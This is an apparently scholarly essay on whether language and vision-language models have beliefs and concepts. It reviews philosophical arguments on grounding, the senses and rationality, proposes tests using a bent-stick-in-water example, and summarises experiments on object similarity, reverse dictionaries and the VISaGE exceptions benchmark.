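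This chatbot would have concepts, but they might not be the same as ours. Butlin argued that they could be the same by using social externalism, the view that the content of a person's concepts depends partly on what the associated words mean in her community. In an example by Tyler Burge, a man suspects that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, but the man still has the concept of arthritis, which is why his suspicion can be false. Butlin's chatbot might similarly call a marker-pen drawing on someone's skin a tattoo. If it changes how it uses the word when a user corrects it, it shows the same kind of deference to other people that lets the man share his doctor's concept. Butlin regarded the chatbot's never having had a headache as just another kind of incomplete understanding.

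Today's assistants start out as text predictors like GPT-3, but further training gives them a function more like that of the medical chatbot that Butlin contrasts with GPT-3. His argument about GPT-3 therefore doesn't show that current assistants lack concepts.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make the stronger claim that language models, including assistants, complete patterns and form no beliefs at all. They describe a model as moving at random through a vast network of tokens, where the text so far only sets the odds of each step. They argue that nothing in this process distinguishes true continuations from false ones. A model is therefore working normally when it makes something up, and when it says something true, either the probabilities happen to match the facts or something outside the model has constrained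 them.

But this description leaves out how the model computes the probabilities. If the probabilities can depend on everything said so far, the description fits any process that produces one word after another, including a person talking. Othello-GPT also assigns probabilities to possible next moves, but it computes them by keeping track of the board. Describing a model's output as a random walk therefore doesn't settle whether the model distinguishes truth from falsehood internally, which has to be tested by experiment.

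### How internal states might come to refer

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, beyond the meaning people give them. This is the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about the vectors in a language model in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in 2023. They propose that an internal state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and the system must have acquired or kept the state because carrying this information helped it succeed.

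Text can supply the information, since people write about herons partly because they have seen them. We learn about quarks and ancient cities through similar causal chains. For the other condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. If this training rewards accurate answers, it will preserve a state that tracks what herons eat because that state helps the model say true things about herons.

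Grindrod objects that GPT-3 was already impressive without such training, and that it would be odd if a fairly minor procedure made the difference between having content and having none. This objection is weaker now that further training contributes much more to what models can do. It also isn't obvious why a system's function should depend on which stage of training made it impressive. A more serious problem is that the rewards often depend on people's ratings of answers, so training favours whatever the raters approve of, including their mistakes. The case for reference is better when the reward depends on the facts themselves, such as whether a program the model wrote runs correctly.

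Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games. If they are right, predicting text well sometimes requires representing more than text. Goldstein and Levinstein cite further evidence from Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers only on sequences generated by hidden processes. The geometry of the networks' activations matched what theory predicts for an ideal observer inferring the state of the process from the sequence, so the networks had come to represent what was producing the sequences. The processes behind human writing include the writers and the world they describe. A language model might represent these too, though perhaps only in part, because they are far more complicated.

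Even if this reply succeeds, it doesn't show that models have human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind or understanding language, and that this content may be partly or wholly alien. For example, a state might respond to herons together with some other things that matter for predicting text, and our word "heron" would then misdescribe it. Butlin's argument suggests a solution, because someone who defers to other speakers can share their concept while sorting things rather differently. But to defer, a model would have to accept correction reliably, and not just repeat the user's latest opinion.

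### Whether thought requires the senses

Some sceptics think that learning from text can never be enough for thought, because a thinker must have perceived something. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They claim that when one islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus can't understand what the message is about. Goldstein and Levinstein find this case unclear. A clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see.

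Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the general principle that thought requires the senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a conscious being that has never sensed anything and has no mental images. It could still judge that one plus one is two, prove that there are infinitely many primes, or think about itself and wonder what causes its thoughts. Chalmers holds that if something seems conceivable, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a reason not to. In this case, the reason would have to be that all thought depends on the senses in some hidden way. Research on humans suggests that some concepts, such as *red*, depend on the senses, but not that concepts of number do.

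Chalmers admits that this argument is not conclusive, and anyone who doubts that whatever is conceivable is possible won't accept it. But sceptics still need to explain why arithmetic, for example, would require eyes or ears. If a pure thinker could also exchange text, he adds, people could tell it about Barack Obama or water, and it could then think about them. Its grasp of *red* would remain partial, like that of someone who had learned all about colour in a black-and-white room. He claims only that a lack of senses doesn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think.

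### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer an argument that says nothing about meaning or the senses:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are rational by nature.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence.
3. So ChatGPT doesn't think.

The conclusion follows from the premises. It also implies that ChatGPT has no beliefs, at least if believing is a kind of thinking, as Chalmers assumes. But it is hard to find a standard of rationality on which both premises are true. If thinkers had to respond correctly to all their evidence, no human would be a thinker. They may have to respond sensibly most of the time, but it is much less clear that ChatGPT fails to meet that standard.

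The evidence on older models is mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein report that GPT-4o and similar models could not solve simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle in which people reason about what others know. But Xie and colleagues compared GPT-2, a much earlier model, with an ideal reasoner that works out a general pattern from a few examples. GPT-2 learned quickly and improved with more examples, much as the ideal reasoner would. Since OpenAI keeps replacing the model behind ChatGPT, a 2024 claim about how ChatGPT handles evidence may no longer be true.

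Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, object that "not rational" can mean either irrational or arational. A gambler who expects to win because he has just lost five times is irrational, but he is still thinking. A rock is arational, because standards of rationality don't apply to it. So if ChatGPT is irrational, it thinks, and if it is arational, it may either not think at all, like the rock, or think in a way that can't be rationally assessed. Their example of such thinking is association, in which one thought leads to another without being a reason for it, as when the thought of salt brings pepper to mind. They claim that if language models think at all, they think only in this way.

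On this reply, models may still think, but an associative thinker would not draw any of its thoughts as conclusions from others, so there would be little point in asking whether it had drawn them well. It is also doubtful that networks can only associate. The network that learned modular addition came to use a general method, which is hard to explain as associating items that had occurred together before. But that network only did addition, and the experiments on larger models are harder to interpret. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" would change the number of legs the model gives whether it inferred the number from the animal or merely associated the two.

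### What images, actions and rewards change

Many of these arguments date from when the best-known models processed only text. Training on images weakens part of the argument from meaning. Suppose a multimodal model receives a photograph of a cricket bat stuck in a window and writes, "A bat is stuck in the window." The photograph produces internal states that could explain why the model wrote "bat", and a photograph of the animal would produce different ones. These states could therefore settle which kind of bat the model meant. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that nothing in a network fixes what its vectors stand for, and a network turns images into vectors too.

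Images are not enough to answer the argument from function either. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model that processes images might represent only patterns of pixels, and that a language model doesn't represent anything new just because a robot carries out its commands. An answer has to show that training selects for states that track things in the world. Training a model to describe photographs does create some pressure to track herons, since the right description depends on what the photograph shows, but the model might instead track what people tend to write under such pictures.

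The argument from function is much weaker for models that learn to act, because its premise that the system's function is to predict text is false of them. Google's Gemini Robotics and the robot models of the company Physical Intelligence train on images, language, the state of a robot's body and its movements together. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot achieve the intended result.

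Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less impressed by multimodal models because they think these models receive ready-made vectors instead of exploring the world with a body. This objection is weaker against a model that learns from a robot's movements. They also argue that tools and searchable documents make a model's answers more convincing without giving it knowledge. That is true if the model has no beliefs for a search result to change, but the claim can't help show that the model has none.

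Chalmers thinks that processing images might allow a model to fully possess the sensory concept *red*, but only if the model has visual experiences, which is far from obvious. He also notes that the version of GPT-4 that could process images did only slightly better on standard written exams than the text-only version.

New kinds of input affect the argument from rationality least, because a model can have more evidence and still not respond to it correctly. Reinforcement could make more difference if it rewards models for using evidence well. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. These agents break a task into parts, test their code and revise their plans when a test fails. This looks like responding to evidence, although someone who thinks models only associate could say that training has merely strengthened useful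 associations.

Goldstein and Levinstein also see three reasons for caution: the user sets the agent's goal, a new session starts without memory of the last one, and the agent's behaviour reflects a mixture of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. A memory outside the model would help with the second problem, but it would make it less clear what has the beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, to another component or to the whole system. If an agent avoids repeating a mistake only because a separate program saved a note about it, the best candidate for having beliefs may be the whole agent rather than the language model inside it.

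## Tests for telling conceptual from nonconceptual outputs

Each of the four views needs a way to tell whether an answer expresses concepts or merely contains a suitable word. Philosophers and psychologists have designed several tests of this for humans and animals, but there seems to be no published scheme for sorting AI outputs into conceptual and nonconceptual ones.

A few proposals come close to a test for telling conceptual from nonconceptual outputs. Chang (2023), in *Concept-Oriented Deep Learning with Large Language Models*, divides knowledge into conceptual and sensory, and holds that text-only models can represent only the conceptual kind while multimodal models can represent both. This division sorts knowledge by the type of input, so whatever a text-only model knows counts as conceptual without any test. SRI's article *Does artificial intelligence really understand us?* describes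 a test of "conceptual consistency", which is meant to show whether a model understands the world or relies on memory. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, recommends borrowing the assessments that scientists have developed for animals, infants and people with brain injuries. It also suggests that models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. A test may work well for infants because certain abilities usually develop together in them, but it may mislead us about a model that has one of those abilities without the others.

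Suppose a straight stick leans in a pond with its lower half under water. Light changes direction as it leaves the water, so the stick looks bent at the surface. A researcher gives a multimodal model a photograph of the stick, and the model outputs, "The stick is bent." She explains refraction, then asks whether the stick would fit into a straight pipe barely wider than the stick.

Some tests can check whether the model has the concept *bent* at all, while others examine the particular state that made it output "bent". The two kinds of test can give different results, because someone who has a concept can still be in a state that doesn't require it. A vision scientist has the concept of a zero-crossing, for example, but her visual system would register zero-crossings just as well if she had never heard of them.

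### Recombining concepts

Evans's generality constraint concerns what it takes to have a concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on nonconceptual content, he held that a thought such as "the stick is bent" draws on two separable abilities. One is the ability to think of the stick, which the thinker could also use to think that the stick is wet. The other is a grasp of what it is to be bent, which she could also apply to a pipe or a road.

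The entry uses infants to show what failing the constraint might look like. When a screen seems to pass through a solid object behind it, infants look longer, so they apparently expect the object to block it. But if this expectation comes from a system that only tracks objects, and the infant can't use its representations for anything else, the infant doesn't meet the constraint. A model would fail similarly if it registered kinks in pictures of sticks but this didn't affect what it said about bent roads.

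To run the test, a researcher would list some objects and properties and try every combination. The model would have to use each resulting sentence properly, for example by choosing the picture that fits "The road is bent" and explaining what would make the sentence false. Producing the sentence wouldn't be enough, since the model can string almost any words together.

The combination may also have appeared in the model's training data. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) deals with this by testing plausible pairs of words that appeared only separately in training. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) discusses a stricter standard, strong systematicity, which requires a model to handle a word in a grammatical position where the word never appeared in training. For example, a model should be able to process "Mathilde knows Sigurd and Sigurd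 knows Olav" even if "Mathilde" was never the subject of a sentence in its training data.

These methods suit small models that researchers train themselves. With a commercial model, nobody outside the company can check its training data, so a researcher would have to invent a word. She could explain that "trindled" things have a single kink in the middle, apply the word only to roads, and then ask whether the stick in the picture is trindled.

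A pass would show that the model can apply *bent* flexibly. Philosophers disagree about how much flexibility having the concept requires, since it isn't obvious that someone who can think that a stick is bent must also be able to think that Tuesday is bent. A pass also wouldn't show that the model was using the concept when it first described the photograph.

### Connecting one belief with others

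In *The nonconceptual content of experience*, Crane starts from the observation that nobody can have just one belief. Someone who believes that cheese is nutritious must also believe that it is edible, or her belief wouldn't be about cheese. Beliefs get their contents partly from their logical relations to other beliefs, from relations that depend on what the beliefs are about, and from their relations to evidence.

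Crane then argues that beliefs need parts because of their role in inference. If all that mattered was whether a belief was true, its content would not need parts. But someone who believes that the stick is bent, that the pipe is bent and that the stick is not the pipe will be disposed to conclude that at least two things are bent. To explain why this inference is good, we have to suppose that the same element, *bent*, occurs in the first two beliefs. For Crane, concepts are the parts of beliefs that explain such inferences, and to have a concept is to have beliefs that are inferentially connected in the right way.

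The researcher can therefore check all three relations before she mentions refraction.

| Relation | Question | Answer to expect if the model believes that the stick is bent |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | If the pipe is bent too, are at least two things bent? | Yes |
| Subject matter | Are the ends of the stick as far apart as they would be if it were straight? | No, they are closer together |
| Evidence | What would it mean if the stick lay flat against a ruler? | That it isn't bent after all |

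The explanation of refraction and the question about the pipe test these relations together, because the model has to revise its answer about the stick and then work out what follows for the pipe. A harder version, which would guard against a memorised answer, could use a leaning stick that looks straight from a place where the others look kinked. Water makes the submerged part of a stick look shallower than it is, so this stick must really bend downwards at the surface. A model that has understood refraction should be able to work this out, whereas one that has only learned to say "It looks bent but it's straight" would probably get it wrong.

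Crane's test doesn't depend on what mechanism produces the inferences, which could be a neural network or even a giant table listing every conclusion next to its premises. Nobody has to look inside the model, so the test is easy to run, but defenders of the representational view may think it too lenient. It also has no pass mark. Crane accepts that people often miss the consequences of their beliefs, so one mistake about the pipe wouldn't prove much.

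He argues that perceptions fail the test. If you see that a table is brown and see that it is rectangular, you don't infer a further perception that it is both. Perceptions can also contradict themselves. After staring at a waterfall, people see nearby rocks as both moving and still, and nobody could knowingly believe that. (Hugh Mellor replied that an experience could be contradictory in this way only if it contained the concept of moving.) Moore's paradox doesn't arise for perception either, since it isn't odd to say "I see the stick as bent, but it isn't."

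### Persisting against belief

The standard example of belief-independence is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length end in small fins, and the line whose fins spread outwards looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both. Crane concludes that seeing one line as longer can't be a belief, or even an inclination to believe. Conclusive evidence that something is false should remove an ordinary inclination to believe it, but here the inclination would remain.

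Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, gives a deeper reason for expecting such states. He argues that an infant can't pick out objects until something has organised the signals from its eyes into edges and areas, so it can't learn to organise those signals by looking at objects. He concludes that humans must be born with a visual mechanism that organises them. He thinks this mechanism is "encapsulated", Jerry Fodor's term for being unaffected by what the person knows or wants.

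Müller gives two reasons for calling the content of this mechanism nonconceptual. First, conceptual content should lead to a belief, but in the Müller-Lyer illusion, the content of perception doesn't if the viewer knows about the illusion. Second, the mechanism is innate and people need it to acquire concepts later, so it can't depend on those concepts.

Only part of this applies to a multimodal model. In the common design, the vision encoder's output doesn't change when the user explains refraction, so the encoder is encapsulated from the conversation, perhaps more completely than the human visual system is. But the encoder is learned rather than innate. It was trained on many pictures, often paired with captions, so other people's concepts may have influenced which differences it registers. Müller's second reason therefore doesn't apply, and the first depends on whether what the encoder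 registers leads the language model to form a belief.

Belief-independence is also a questionable test in humans. Müller and Athanassios Raftopoulos later claimed that content is nonconceptual if and only if it comes from mechanisms that a person's knowledge can't affect. But Müller had earlier noted that once you have found a face hidden in a picture, you can't stop seeing it, even though you needed a learned concept to find it. So being unable to get rid of a perception doesn't show that it is nonconceptual.

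The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the opposite problem, that a state may depend on what a person knows and still be nonconceptual. When people adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey, they made it slightly blue, because their knowledge that bananas are yellow made a truly grey one look yellowish. Fiona Macpherson argues that their experience could still be nonconceptual, because someone who had never heard of bananas or yellow could have an experience of the same type.

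The test requires asking a model separately how the stick is and how it looks, since "The stick is bent" could answer either question. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, applied this distinction to 25 illusions. Each question came in eight versions. One stated a false fact, others asked how the picture looked, named the illusion or asked what was physically true, and the last gave the correct answer and then asked how the picture looked. Watanabe also drew each illusion in a reversed form and in a form without the features that cause it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, reversing the fins should make the other line look longer, so a model that just prefers to answer "top" won't appear to have the illusion.

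The stick test needs similar controls. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) showed models pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none, such as crooked lines that really are crooked. Many of the models reported an illusion anyway. The researcher should therefore add photographs of a straight stick and a bent stick out of water. If a model answers that the bent stick is "really straight", it is responding to the picture's resemblance to a textbook example rather than to the shape of the stick in the photograph.

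If the model passes these controls and reports that the stick still looks bent after accepting that it is straight, this is some evidence of a visual state that belief doesn't affect. But the model could also have learned to say this from its training text, in which people write that sticks in water look bent even to those who know better. Watanabe's models often reported an illusion even after the prompt stated the truth, and Watanabe concludes that one can't tell from the results whether a perception resisted belief or the models had learned how people describe such figures.

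### Differences too fine for concepts

The fineness-of-grain argument about colour chips also applies to angles. Suppose the researcher shows the model two sticks whose apparent kinks measure 12 and 14 degrees. The model calls both "bent" and has no more specific concept for either, but it reliably picks out the one with the sharper kink. Its visual states would then capture a difference that its concepts don't, and so would count as nonconceptual.

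If a model said "about 12 degrees", that would show that it has a more specific concept than *bent*, but not that its visual state represents the angle in degrees. Christopher Peacocke makes a similar point about people, who can see exactly how far away a tree is without seeing the distance in metres or feet.

McDowell would reply that the model has a concept it could express as "bent like that". His critics require such a concept to outlast the sample, but that test is hard to apply to a model. It is too easy while the photograph stays in the model's context, because the model can consult the picture again. If the researcher removes the photograph, the test becomes too hard, because the model keeps only the words it has written, whereas a person who looks away still remembers what she saw.

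The stick example also faces a problem that Heck raised against McDowell. If someone hallucinates a shade that exists nowhere, "that shade" has nothing to refer to. Similarly, no part of the stick in the pond has an angle of 12 degrees, so "that angle" seems to have nothing to refer to. McDowell's defenders could answer that the photograph contains such an angle even if the stick doesn't.

Even if the reply from "like that" works, it doesn't prove that perception is conceptual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that it would show only that a perceiver can have a concept for everything she sees. McDowell would also have to show that she couldn't see it without the concept. The model's ability to say "bent like that" therefore can't settle whether its state was conceptual when it processed the visual input.

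### Thinking about what isn't there

A frog may respond to flies that are near or far, fast or slow, in any combination, but only when there is a fly. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp thinks such recombination isn't enough for concepts, because a thinker must also be able to entertain many of the new combinations when she isn't confronted with the things they represent. Camp calls this ability stimulus independence.

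It isn't obvious what counts as a stimulus for a language model. If any prompt counts, no model can pass, because models only produce text in response to prompts. If only the object counts, a text-only model passes automatically, because it never encounters a stick. A fairer version of the test would check whether the model uses a concept that neither the picture nor the prompt suggests. The researcher could start a new conversation without the photograph and ask what kind of stick to use to push a blockage out of a narrow pipe. A model with the concept should mention that the stick must be straight.

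The model's internal states could provide further evidence. If *straight* influenced its choice of a stick before it mentioned straightness, that would be good evidence that the concept was available without a stimulus. The unstated "spider" influenced Sonnet 4.5's answer about legs in a similar way.

Nicholas Shea's account requires a different kind of flexibility. He starts from the representations that people combine freely when they deliberate, and argues that these also connect general reasoning with special-purpose systems, such as those for movement, spatial layout and judging how good or bad something is. When you wonder whether a sofa will fit through a door, you can use your concepts of the sofa and the door to set up a simulation in your spatial system, then reason from the result. Shea calls this "plug-and-play". The results from several such systems form one picture of the situation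 in what he calls a global playground.

The question about a narrow pipe doesn't test this, because the model can answer it with the verbal rule that bent things don't fit into straight pipes. A wider pipe makes the rule fail. Suppose the stick is a metre long, one centimetre thick and bent by 10 degrees in the middle. The kink then lies

50 cm × sin 5° ≈ 4.4 cm

from the straight line between the stick's ends. Adding the thickness gives about 5.4 centimetres, so the stick would go into a pipe 6 centimetres wide but not into one 5 centimetres wide. A person could get a rough idea of this by imagining it. A model that answered correctly for many sticks and pipes might be simulating them too, but it might also be doing the trigonometry. To tell which, researchers would have to find spatial representations inside the model and show that changing them changes the answer.

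In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea replies to Sarah Fisher's point that language models seem to lack many of these special-purpose systems. He agrees that they therefore can't think in the way he describes in humans, at least for now. But he suggests that a model that has learned which colours resemble which might already have a special-purpose system for colour, in which it could run simulations.

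Shea also denies that this has to settle whether models have concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined minimally, as anything a thinker can combine freely with other concepts, or more richly, as something that requires simulation, working memory and control of attention. Many more systems have concepts in the minimal sense, but they may lack the powers of inference he describes in humans. His approach seems sensible, but anyone who says a model "has concepts" should then specify which of these abilities they have found.

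### Where the tests disagree

Suppose the researcher has explained refraction and then asks whether the stick is bent, whether it would fit the narrow pipe, and how it looks. The table shows what Crane's test and belief-independence would imply for five possible replies.

| Reply | Crane's test | Belief-independence |
|---|---|---|
| "It's straight and would fit, but it still looks bent." | The judgement that it is straight is conceptual. The look has no effect on it, so the look is nonconceptual. | The look is nonconceptual, because it persists against a contrary belief. |
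| "It's straight and would fit, and it no longer looks bent." | The judgement is conceptual. | There is no sign of a nonconceptual state. |
| "It's bent and wouldn't fit." | "Bent" is partly conceptual. The model draws a consequence from it but doesn't revise it. | There is no verdict, because the model may not believe that the stick is straight. |
| "It's bent, but it would fit." | "Bent" is nonconceptual, because the model draws no conclusion from it. | "Bent" is nonconceptual, because it persists although the model treats the stick as straight. |
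| "It's straight, but it wouldn't fit." | "Straight" is not conceptual, because the model draws no conclusion from it. | "Straight" seems conceptual, because the model said it in response to the explanation. |

In the third reply, the model still calls the stick "bent" after the explanation. This would show that the output is belief-independent, as the Müller-Lyer illusion is, only if the model believed the stick was straight. Viewers of the illusion believe the lines are equal, but this model shows no sign of believing that the stick is straight. It may just be failing to revise its answer, or it may even be reasonable, because the explanation shows that a straight stick would look like this, not that this stick is straight. The researcher should add that someone has taken the stick out and laid it against a ruler.

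The two tests conflict most clearly on the last reply. The model has changed what it says about the stick, as a believer would, but nothing else has changed with it. Crane's test gives the better result here, because a model could just be repeating the word "straight" from the explanation.

The other tests don't distinguish between the five replies. Every reply combines *stick* with *bent* or *straight* and concerns a pipe that isn't in the photograph, which is very slight evidence that the model meets Evans's and Camp's conditions. No reply shows whether the model used a spatial system, as Shea's account requires, or whether it can see differences too fine for its concepts, so the researcher needs the further trials to test for these.

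These tests might give different results for the same model. Suppose a model says "It's bent, but it would fit." It then uses *bent* correctly of roads and pipes, and of sticks it has never seen, but can't say which bent sticks would fit into a wider pipe. On Evans's and Camp's criteria it has the concept *bent*, and on Shea's account it has the concept only in the narrow sense. Crane's test and belief-independence would still imply that its description of the photograph came from a nonconceptual state. These results are consistent, because a person who has the concept *bent* also sees sticks in water as bent without applying the concept.

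### Sentences and the states behind them

An output such as "The stick is bent" isn't conceptual merely because it is a sentence. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) observes that the verbal outputs of AI systems seem to have the same content as sentences in a natural language. But it also notes that other systems produce probabilities, pictures or moves in a game, and that an image-recognition program might have only two contents, "cat" and "dog". An engineer could build a program that classifies sticks in photographs as bent or straight, and could make it report "bent" with the number 0.93, by turning on a red light or with the words "The stick is bent", without changing which concepts, if any, it has.

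Sainsbury (2025) explains in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* that Evans thought it was easy to become able to use a name to refer to someone, but intellectually demanding to think about that person. If the same is true of "the stick", a model could use the phrase correctly without being able to think about the stick.

An output can also differ in form from the state that led to it. Kelly writes in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* that a central problem for Evans was how people get from a nonconceptual experience of an object to a conceptual judgement about it. Someone who looks at the stick sees its exact colour, thickness and apparent angle all at once. Her statement that it is bent carries none of this detail. The philosopher Fred Dretske called the way her experience carries information analog and the way her statement does digital. The digital form of her statement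 doesn't show that her experience was digital too.

A model may make a similar transition somewhere between the photograph and the answer. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) compared directions derived from pictures with directions derived from text for the same concepts. The text direction closest to a concept's visual direction belonged to the same concept in 4% of cases at layer 13 and 67% at layer 53. A researcher who examines an early layer may therefore reach a different verdict about the same answer from one who examines a late layer. The result doesn't show that the later states are conceptual, though, because two directions can match without playing any part in inference.

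An output without words can also be evidence of a concept. Suppose a robot tries to grasp the submerged end of the stick and misses, because the end looks shallower than it is. Someone explains refraction, and the robot reaches lower and succeeds. Its output is a movement, but the state that guided its arm responded to evidence and led to a suitable action. On Crane's test, that movement is better evidence of a concept than the sentence "The stick is straight" from a model that still says the stick wouldn't fit the pipe.

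## How language and vision models perform on tests of concepts

Few experiments on models directly apply a philosopher's test of concepts. Most come from psychology and computer science and measure an ability that at least one of these tests requires, such as whether a model can keep general information about lions separate from information in its input about one particular lion.

### Which things a model treats as alike

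Psychologists often study concepts with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Whether people pair two objects depends on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine have more in common.

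Researchers can work back from millions of such choices to the features that people were comparing. They give each object a list of numbers, one for each of a set of unnamed dimensions, and none of the numbers can be negative. The similarity of two objects, xᵢ · xⱼ, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The probability that someone pairs i with j and rejects k is then

P = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)].

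A computer starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make the actual choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of the numbers towards zero. The researchers name a dimension only after this, by looking at which objects score highly on it.

Suppose there are just two dimensions, food and drink. The tomato has the numbers (2, 0), milk (1, 1), wine (1, 3) and the table (0, 0). With the table as the third object, the tomato and milk have a similarity of 2 and the other pairs have 0, so people should pair the tomato with milk 79% of the time (e²/(e² + 1 + 1)). With wine as the third object, milk and wine have a similarity of 4 and the other two pairs have 2. The chance of pairing the tomato with milk drops to 11%, although neither object's numbers have changed.

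In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to ChatGPT-3.5, which read descriptions of objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw photographs. Each model made 4.7 million choices about 1,854 common objects, for comparison with a set of choices from 12,340 people. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model and could name most of them, such as "animal-related" and "food-related". Fairly strong correlations (above 0.4) linked 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's to a human dimension. But people also had dimensions for red, white and black, which both models lacked, and used more dimensions for each object than the models did.

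These two models are now very old. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a more recent family of open models, on the task with 453,642 sets of three photographs. Since people often disagree about the odd one out, even a perfect predictor would match only about 69% of individual human choices.

| How Qwen3-VL chose | Agreement with people |
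|---|---|
| Guessing (for comparison) | 33% |
| Answering immediately | 37–41% |
| Reasoning step by step first | 52–55% |
| After training on people's choices, with reasons attached | 56–57% |
| Best possible (for comparison) | 69% |

When the models answered immediately, they got 11% to 23% of the way from guessing to the best possible score, compared with 54% to 62% when they reasoned first. So the models had much of the information needed to compare objects as people do, but used little of it when they answered immediately. When the smallest model was told which dimension had mattered most to people, its agreement with them fell from 53% to 49%.

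Other ways of measuring similarity can give a more favourable result. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge how similar pairs of natural objects were. The dimensions they recovered from those judgments corresponded closely to the main dimensions of human perception.

However, similarity is only weak evidence of concepts. Herons and egrets are very similar, but no heron is an egret. Someone who has both concepts knows this, and a list of similarities doesn't include it. These results show that models sort objects partly as we do, but not that they draw the right conclusions from that sorting, which is what Crane and Brandom would want to know.

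### From a description to a concept

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in LLaMA3-70B, an open model that learned only from text. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model receives a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to supply the word. The model gave exactly the right word for 79.5% of the descriptions when its prompt included one example of the task, and for 89.5% when it included 24.

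The model might have memorised which words go with which definitions. To test this, Xu and colleagues paired a description with a meaningless label in the prompt and then asked the model about the same description. With no other examples, the model repeated the label. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the proper word. Copying the nearest match in the prompt doesn't easily explain this change, but the model could still have relied on definitions from its training.

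The researchers also examined the internal states from which the model produced its answers. They measured how similar each concept's state was to the others, then changed the examples in the prompt. The pattern of similarities stayed largely the same. Its correlation with the pattern produced by 120 examples was 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24. The pattern also predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, against a best possible score of 67.7%. This is close to what Qwen3-VL achieved by reasoning about photographs, even though LLaMA3-70B had never processed an image. The worst errors were about colour and texture.

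One of Xu and colleagues' results bears on whether these states have parts, as Crane thinks the contents of beliefs must. They used the model's states to rank things on 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by speed or by size, and compared the rankings with people's ratings. The median correlation was 0.82. The model's single state for *cheetah*, which is among the fastest animals but only medium-sized, therefore seems to contain separate information about speed and size. But Xu and colleagues point out that a model doesn't necessarily use these states when it writes ordinary text. If it doesn't, the states fail Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that the model must rely on a state for it to count as a belief.

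### Lions in general and the lion in the picture

The generalisation that lions have manes allows for exceptions, so someone who has the concept of a lion can look at a maneless lioness without concluding that lions have no manes. *VISaGE* (Frank and Allaway, 2025) tested whether models can do the same.

The test starts from typical features that people had listed for 171 kinds of thing. GPT-3.5 suggested exceptions, such as lionesses and three-legged cats, and the researchers checked these by hand and added more of their own. The test has 1,601 pictures of exceptions and the same number of typical pictures. Eleven open models, with between 2 and 12 billion weights, answered yes-or-no questions about the pictures. The table uses lions as the example, but its figures are the eleven models' average accuracy on all the questions of each type.

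| Question | Picture | Correct answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do lions have manes? | Male lion | Yes | 82% |
| Do lions have manes? | Lioness | Yes | 39% |
| Do lionesses have manes? | Lioness | No | 73% |
| Do lionesses have manes? | Male lion | No | 60% |
| Does this lion have a mane? | Male lion | Yes | 79% |
| Does this lion have a mane? | Lioness | No | 71% |
| Does this lioness have a mane? | Lioness | No | 74% |

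The result in the second row is worse than guessing. When shown a lioness, the models wrongly answered "no" to "Do lions have manes?" 61% of the time. They correctly answered "no" to "Does this lion have a mane?" 71% of the time. A perfect model would always say yes to the first question and no to the second, but the difference in wording changed these models' answers only about a tenth of the time.

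Frank and Allaway explain this by the models' training on matching pictures and text, which taught them to treat any picture as relevant to the question. They checked this in the smallest model with Shapley values, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. The picture contributed only slightly more when the question was about a particular animal. It also contributed more when it showed an exception.

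Many models also had the opposite problem to some degree, and were less accurate about a particular animal when it was an exception. But four models were more accurate about exceptions. Frank and Allaway suggest that these four treated the question as a sign that something was unusual, because people seldom ask whether a lion has a mane when it obviously does. A simpler explanation is that they were biased toward answering no. The same four did worst on the typical pictures, where the right answer was yes.

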